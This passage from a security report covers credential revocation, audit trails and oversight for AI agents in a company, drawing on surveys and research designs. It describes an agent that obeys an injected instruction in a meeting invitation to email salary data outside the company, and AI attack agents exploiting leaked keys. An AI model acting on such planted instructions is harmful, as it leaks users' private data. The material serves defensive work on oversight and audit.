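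Attackers can act within minutes, as in the five-minute intrusion that Microsoft disclosed. Help Net Security reports that some of the attacking agent's requests failed at first because they used the wrong version of the cloud vault's interface. About 28 seconds later, the agent succeeded with the right version, without human help.

AI agents used in attacks do not need special software to find secrets. GitGuardian has catalogued about 45 attack frameworks built on AI agents, counting variants, and only four include a dedicated secret scanner. The others rely on general abilities such as running commands and reading web pages.

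Adding up the delays shows how hard it is for a person to stop an attack in time. Suppose an alert arrives two minutes after one of the company's keys leaks, an administrator takes ten minutes to read it and decide what to do, and cancelling the key takes one minute. The total is 13 minutes, so an attack that begins immediately and takes five minutes finishes before the key is cancelled. If software cancels the key as soon as the alert arrives, the total falls to three minutes, which is soon enough to interrupt the attack.

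With automatic cancellation, a false alarm would stop every agent that uses the key. The company can easily accept this for a key that reads bug reports. For the payment key, it has to weigh a few hours without refunds against what a thief could do in ten minutes, ideally before an alert arrives.

### The cost of cancelling too much

Salesforce's later response to the Drift theft shows that a broad cancellation can cut off products with no sign of compromise. Its *Security Advisories* record that the company disabled Drift's connection on August 27 and all other Salesloft connections the next day, as a precaution. These included Salesloft's main sales product, where investigators had found no malicious activity.

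Customers could still use that product, but it no longer recorded their work in Salesforce or imported records from there. Sales forecasts became outdated or inaccessible. Salesforce later restored the connections, except Drift's, as Martin reports in *Salesforce Re-Enables Salesloft Integrations (Except Drift) Following Hacks*. Each customer's data could flow again only after Salesloft's staff had helped reconcile the records that had diverged in the meantime.

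The investigation eventually found only limited reconnaissance in the environment of Salesloft's main product, so this part of the shutdown probably prevented little. Salesforce could not have known that on August 28. When it is unclear how far an attacker has got, cancelling connections broadly is worthwhile if *pL* > *C*, where *p* is the chance that the extra connections are compromised, *L* is the loss that cancelling them would prevent if they are, and *C* is the loss that the interruption would cause.

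Suppose the example company suspects one agent and considers stopping the agents of all 40 engineers for four hours. At $50 an hour for each engineer's lost work, that would cost $8,000. If there is a 5% chance that the intruder has reached the other agents and could cause a further $400,000 of damage, the expected loss from leaving them running is $20,000, so the company should stop them all. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is $4,000, so it should stop only the suspected agent. These figures are invented, and in a real incident the probability that the intruder has reached other agents is the hardest to estimate.

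### Agents that several people have authorised

If Alice leaves the company in the ordinary way, no intruder is involved, so the company can aim to cancel exactly the access that depended on her. This is harder when agents share work. Suppose Alice's release agent and her colleague Ben's support agent have both authorised the same summary agent to summarise bug reports, and the summary agent has authorised a posting agent to publish the results.

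Liu and colleagues propose a rule for such cases, which they call VERA (Verifiable Edge Revocation for Agents). An agent loses access only if every chain of authorisation leading to it included the withdrawn delegation. If *G* is the network of delegations and *e* is the one the company withdraws, the agents that should lose access are

*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) ∖ reach(*G* ∖ {*e*}).

Here reach(*G*) is the set of agents with at least one unbroken chain from a trusted starting point, such as the company itself. *T* is the set of agents that had access before the withdrawal but not afterwards. When the company withdraws Alice's delegation to the summary agent, both shared agents still have a chain through Ben, so *T* is empty and neither should stop.

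Simpler methods can revoke too much access or too little. One common approach cancels the agent that received the withdrawn delegation and everything below it. Here it would stop the summary agent and the posting agent, although Ben still needs them. Another cancels only agents within the company's own systems. If only Alice's agent had authorised a contractor's agent on another company's servers, the contractor's agent would keep its access.

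When several delegations are withdrawn at once, the program has to remove all of them from *G* before it calculates who still has access. If Alice and Ben leave on the same day and the program processes each departure separately, it finds nothing to cancel either time, because each calculation still includes the other person's delegation. If it then combines the two empty results, the summary agent keeps its access with nobody left to authorise it. Liu and colleagues tested 39,991 sets of withdrawals on randomly generated networks. Combining separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets.

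In 13 of 25 combinations of workflow and input run in LangGraph, at least one agent had more than one source of authority. Across 1,960 simulated withdrawals, cancelling everything below the withdrawn delegation gave the right result 35.7% of the time, and staying within one organisation's systems did so 49% of the time. VERA was right every time, but only because its formula also defined the right result.

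Liu and colleagues designed most of these workflows for the test, so the percentages do not measure how often real companies would make such mistakes. But shared agents do occur in practice. Of 18 networks that the researchers extracted from public LangGraph applications and could analyse this way, 8 contained an agent with more than one source of authority.

The rule suits agents that need only one valid authorisation. If the company requires both Alice and Ben to approve payments, an agent should lose the right to make them as soon as either person leaves, so the company needs a different rule. It also needs a signed record of every delegation, but is unlikely to have one if 40 engineers start agents on their own laptops.

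VERA identifies who should lose access. For a network of 2,000 agents, this calculation took about two milliseconds, and checking the signed evidence took less than half a second. But VERA does not deliver the cancellation, which still has to reach every server, and tokens already issued may still have to expire, so Alice's 58 minutes would remain.

An agent with a valid authorisation also needs a working credential. If the summary agent posts its results with Alice's chat token, it will stop when the company cancels that token, even though Ben has authorised the agent and still relies on it. Giving the shared agent its own service account avoids this, because the company can then cancel all of Alice's credentials without cancelling the agent's.

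## Tracing an agent's action to a person

After Alice leaves, the company may still have to explain what her agents did. Suppose a customer questions a $40 refund from her last morning. The payment system's log shows that the refund was issued with the company's key, but every engineer's agent uses that key through the shared MCP server for payments. To find out who was responsible, the company needs an audit trail covering every step from Alice's instruction to the refund.

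### What one record contains

A complete record of the refund might look like this, with invented values.

| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| When did the call happen? | November 30, 2026, 09:41:07 UTC |
| Which person was the agent working for? | `u-1042` (Alice) |
| Which agent and session made the call? | `refund-agent`, session `s-7731` |
| What had the person asked for? | Task `t-204`, stored with the session |
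| Which tool, with which arguments? | `refund_order`: order 1182, $40 |
| Which credential did it use? | `payment-key-3` (a label for the key, without the key itself) |
| Which rule allowed it? | `refunds-up-to-50`, version 6 |
| What happened? | The payment system accepted it as refund `rf-5520` |
| Which request was it? | `req-8f31` |

The record needs to include the version of the rule that applied, because the company may change the rule. If someone raises the refund limit from $50 to $500 in December, an auditor can't tell from a record that shows only "allowed" whether a $400 refund in November broke the rule.

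Surapani and colleagues would also record what the tool returned and which earlier text led to the call. They note that the links between a call and its causes are the part that takes the most resources to store and search.

The log should include refused calls too. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to email the user's salary details to an outside address. The agent tries to look up the salary and then to send the email, but a control outside the model refuses both calls. Without a record of the refusals, the company might never learn that someone had planted the instruction, and a user could not challenge a mistaken refusal.

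Even a complete record may not show what the person meant. A signature can prove that the holder of a key authorised an action, but Surapani and colleagues regard proof of intent as an open problem. If Alice told her agent to "sort out yesterday's refunds", the log can show her words and the refund for order 1182, but not that she meant to include that order. It could show that only if she had approved the refund individually, as SUDP allows.

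### Joining four logs

No single system at the company holds all these fields, so an investigator has to assemble them from four logs. This is much easier if the agent application gives each tool call a random identifier, such as `req-8f31`, and sends it with the call. The application should create the identifier because a model might leave it out or reuse an old one. The investigator then works backwards from the refund.

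1. The payment system's log shows refund `rf-5520`, the time, and the key that issued it.
2. The broker's log, which here belongs to the shared MCP server, links `rf-5520` to `req-8f31`. It also shows the user, the session and the rule that allowed the call.
3. The agent session's log contains the tool call under `req-8f31`, after the instruction that Alice typed.
4. The identity provider's log shows that Alice signed in at 09:02 and that her agent application obtained access to the MCP server at 09:40.

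The request identifier rarely reaches both ends of this chain. An outside service may have nowhere to store it, so the broker has to save the service's own reference, here `rf-5520`. The identity provider does not receive individual tool calls, so the investigator has to match the provider's log entries by user and token.

Lynch and Panchal publish excerpts from the linked logs of a web application, an agent, an MCP server and HashiCorp's Vault. When a user called Bob asks for a list of all products, the same identifier appears in every log. Matching the entries by time alone would have been difficult. The MCP server's entry is stamped 08:22:01 and Vault's 00:22:01, although the events were a fraction of a second apart, because Vault uses universal time and the other systems apparently use local time.

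Such a log can also reveal excess permissions. Here Vault gave Bob's request a database login from a role called `readwrite`.

### Retrieving a key and using it

Lynch and Panchal's excerpts do not include the database's own log, so they show that the MCP server obtained a login but not which queries it ran. Any log of secret retrieval has the same limitation. If an agent fetches the payment key at 09:40 and keeps it, the secrets manager records one retrieval, whether the agent then issues 500 refunds or none. A broker that adds the key to each request can record every use that passes through it.

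Dynamic secrets make it easier to connect the retrieval of a credential with its use, because each database login has its own user name and the database can log that name with every query. Vault's log contains only a hash of the name, which is hard to turn back into the original. An administrator can take the name from the database's log, use Vault to hash it, and search Vault's log for the result.

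### Where the trail breaks

If all 40 engineers' agents post to the chat service through one bot account, the service's log identifies only the bot, and the company needs the broker's log to trace a message to a person. South describes gateways that accept a token identifying both user and agent, then exchange it for the simple API key that an older service expects. If the company lost the gateway's log, the service's records would not show who had requested what. Surapani and colleagues found a similar gap in the documentation of Amazon Bedrock Agents, a managed platform. Each call can be traced to the agent's role, but the role does not identify the person behind the call.

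If an agent uses Alice's own token, the service may record the agent's calls as hers. Giving the agent a separate token, even one that belongs to her account, helps distinguish its calls from hers if the service logs the token used for each call.

According to Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 43% of organisations run agents under shared service accounts and 31% let them use a person's identity. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) adds that 36% give agents their own identities and 12% are unsure. The figures add up to more than 100% because many organisations use several methods.

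**Calls that bypass the broker** don't appear in its log. Alice's agent could run GitHub's command-line tool with the login on her laptop, and only GitHub would record the call centrally. The company can look for such calls by comparing the broker's log with each service's records. If the payment system shows 112 refunds in a week and the broker shows 109, three refunds bypassed the broker. The company can prevent such calls by making sure only the broker has a working key.

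Agents that hand work to others can lose the link to the person who set the task. Suppose Alice's agent asks a second agent to check an order, and that agent asks a third to issue the refund. Each may sign in correctly, but an agent in the middle may shorten the task or drop the identifier that links it to Alice. If each handover preserves the identifier 95% of the time, only about 77% of calls remain traceable after five handovers (0.95⁵). Each agent should pass on the original identifier and add one for its own step.

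Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for calls that have a valid credential but that nobody can connect to a task a person authorised. They consider such calls more dangerous than calls without a login because the calls look legitimate. The problem is worse when the second agent belongs to a contractor, whose logs the company may not be able to see. The company can require access to those logs in the contract, but it still needs a shared identifier to match the entries with its own.

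### Secrets and personal data in logs

A detailed log attracts thieves because it may contain users' instructions, customers' personal data and the contents of tokens. It should identify a credential without including it. Vault does this by replacing each secret with a hash that also depends on a random value. If a password later appears in a public repository, an administrator can hash it the same way and find the request that created it. Without the random value, a hash would protect a long random key but not an order number, because anyone could hash every possible number and compare the results.

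Lynch and Panchal advise developers to keep secrets and personal information out of the headers that carry the request identifier. But the identifier in their example ends in "Bob", and Vault's entry contains Bob's email address. The example company could instead use a code such as `u-1042` and keep the list that matches codes to names elsewhere.

The log of an agent session is harder to clean because it contains whatever the agent read, including customer details from bug reports and any keys that scripts printed. Removing all of this would also remove the evidence of which document misled an agent. The company could instead keep short records, like the one for Alice's refund, in one store and the full session text in a second store with tighter access and earlier deletion.

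Engineers could read the short records of their own agents, while security staff could search everyone's. Opening another person's session text could require a stated reason and a second person's approval, with a log entry for each viewing. Without these controls, a manager could use a security log to monitor staff.

Organisations should keep the short records for longer than an attack is likely to go unnoticed. In both the Drift and LiteLLM cases, about five months passed between the first intrusion or leak and the discovery or attack. A company that deleted its logs after 90 days would have lost its records of how both incidents began.

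Storage is unlikely to stop a company from logging every call its agents make. If 40 engineers each have an agent that makes 100 calls a day, the agents will produce a million records in 250 working days, or about one gigabyte at one kilobyte per record. Outside services may delete their logs sooner, so the company should copy the entries it needs.

### Records that reveal tampering

If an agent can write to its own log, the agent or an intruder who takes control of it may also be able to change the log. Ganesan proposes to prevent this with the Agent Authenticator, a separate program that holds an agent's keys in secure hardware and signs its requests.

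1. The agent asks to perform an action on an outside service.
2. The authenticator checks the action against limits that a person has signed. It then signs the request or refuses it.
3. In either case it writes a record of the agent, the person whose authority it used, the action, the target and the decision.
4. It links the record to the previous one and signs it with a key that the agent cannot use.
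5. It includes a fingerprint of the latest record in what it sends to the service, and regularly registers a fingerprint with an independent log.

The simplest link is *h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *r*ₙ), where *r*ₙ is the new record, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, ‖ joins the two, and H produces a new fingerprint from the result. Changing $40 to $4 in record 500 would change *h*₅₀₀ and every fingerprint after it. An intruder could recalculate those fingerprints, but would need the authenticator's key to sign the altered records.

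The copies held by outside services would also not match the new chain. These copies matter most if someone deletes the newest records, because the remaining chain is shorter but still consistent.

Ganesan describes the records as tamper-evident, not tamper-proof. An administrator could stop the authenticator, but its regular signed signal would stop too, leaving a provable gap. Coverage is weaker for edits to local files, which require no credential, so the authenticator relies on the agent's own software to report them and labels the records accordingly. A record of a signed refund request also does not prove that the payment system paid the refund. Ganesan has not built a full version of the design, so there are no measurements of its speed or usability.

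*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes a related design with a working prototype. The design links signed records of the messages agents send each other. To protect privacy, it stores only cryptographic fingerprints of the messages, so the company would still need a copy of a disputed message to check it against its fingerprint. The full system, which also checks agents' tools and models, added less than 0.02% overhead in tests with 5 to 20 agents.

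Surapani and colleagues' September 2026 review rated ten groups of mechanisms on whether they provide tamper-resistant records that lead back to a person. It gave a "substantial" rating to tokens that each agent signs as it hands over work and to records of the causes of an action. Rules that require organisations to keep records received "partial". The other seven groups, including OAuth and workload identity, received "none", although they help with other requirements such as expiry.

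For agents, the best-rated mechanisms exist mainly as designs and prototypes. The review concludes that audit works fairly well within one organisation but fails between organisations, because nobody holds all the records. It rates an MCP server with OAuth as "partial" and Bedrock Agents as "substantial", and warns that both record individual components instead of whole workflows. The ratings are based on published papers and documentation, not tests.

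Without waiting for these designs, a company can have its broker send each record immediately to a separate account where the people who run the agents cannot edit or delete anything.

### Access reviews and alerts

A log is useful only if someone reads it or software checks it. A regular access review needs an inventory of agents and their credentials. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists questions that an inventory should answer, including which agents exist, where they run, what credentials they have, who approved them and who owns them now. Reviewers at the example company would look for:

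- credentials whose owner has left or changed jobs
- credentials that no agent has used since the last review
- permissions that an agent has but never uses, such as merging code
- tools that someone added after the agent's approval
- agents left over from abandoned trials

Checking 480 separate credentials takes 24 hours at three minutes each. With a broker, the company has 12 keys and 40 sign-ins to check, which takes about two and a half hours. The logs also help reviewers narrow permissions. If Alice's agent has only read bug reports for three months, its next token probably does not need to include permission to change code.

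It is often unclear who owns an agent. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), only 15% of respondents said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* found that 49% of organisations that limit agents to an approved list of MCP connections have a team that regularly maintains and audits the list. A list that nobody updates may still include connections the company no longer uses.

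Alerts detect sudden changes that happen between reviews. Surapani and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's tool calls, arguments and access to data with its usual behaviour. The example company might send an alert when an agent contacts a new service, issues many refunds in a few minutes or receives several refusals in a row. An attempt to use a cancelled key should also trigger an alert, because it may come from a thief or from an agent that the company forgot.

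Agents do not follow fixed steps, so unusual behaviour is often harmless. At 4,000 calls a day, a rule that wrongly flags 1% of calls produces 40 false alarms, which would take ten hours to investigate at 15 minutes each. A rule that wrongly flags 0.1% would reduce that to one hour. The company could start with a few precise rules for payments and live databases, where a missed warning would do the most harm.

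### How many organisations can trace their agents

Survey results on tracing agents' actions depend heavily on how the question is worded. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

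The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes secure computing, has run several other surveys. A security vendor paid for each one and helped write the questions. The survey for Strata covered tracing (methods in Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), and the one for Token Security covered unknown agents (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports what the survey for Cequence found about audit trails. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) presents the company's own survey of security executives.

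| Survey and sponsor | Sample | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Strata | 285 IT and security professionals, September–October 2025 | Can reliably trace agents' actions "to a human or system" in all environments | 28% |
| The same survey | The same | Maintain a real-time inventory of agents | 21% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Aembit | 228 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | Cannot clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's | 68% |
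| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | Discovered previously unknown agents in the past year | 82% |
| SecurityInfoWatch, on the survey for Cequence | 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, published August 2026 | Cannot "easily and completely" produce one agent's audit trail for the past 30 days | 46% |
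| Okta | 306 security executives, completed June 2026 | Are confident that they can identify all their agents | 47% |

All the survey's sponsors sell products for this problem. The 28% figure includes organisations that could trace an agent's actions only to a system, which is easier than tracing them to a person. But Surapani and colleagues describe it as the share that can trace actions to a human sponsor, and suggest that accountability may be absent in about three quarters of deployments. Another 46% could trace actions in some environments, 9% could not trace them at all, and 16% were unsure.

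An organisation that cannot produce an audit trail "easily and completely" may still be able to produce one with a few days' work. A company may discover an unknown agent because it has started looking properly, so the 82% figure does not show how many organisations still have agents they don't know about. But 68% of respondents in the same survey were highly confident in their visibility, so at least half must have been highly confident and also found an unknown agent.

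None of these figures comes from watching an organisation trace a real action. The example company could test itself by picking ten random calls from its outside services' logs and timing how long it takes to find the person behind each.

### Standards and legal duties

The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging only for systems it classifies as high-risk (Article 12), and their providers must keep the logs (Article 19). An agent that ranks job applicants might qualify, because employment is among the fields the Act lists, but one that summarises bug reports is very unlikely to. The Act exempts some narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, but never systems that profile people.

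These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for some providers and August 2, 2028 for others.

Lynch and Panchal say their design can help companies comply with the AI Act, but the Act does not require any particular design. Surapani and colleagues stress that the Act requires outcomes, such as traceability, so a company cannot comply just by buying a product with detailed logs.

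Other rules depend on what data an agent handles. HIPAA, the US law on health information, and PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, both have audit requirements. The company's refund tool uses order numbers, so its agents may never see card details, but the company should confirm with its payment provider which requirements still apply.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, can apply to the log if it contains personal data. When the GDPR applies, the company must document its legal basis for keeping the data and be able to give people access to what it holds about them. After leaving the company, Alice could therefore ask for the records of what her agents did in her name.
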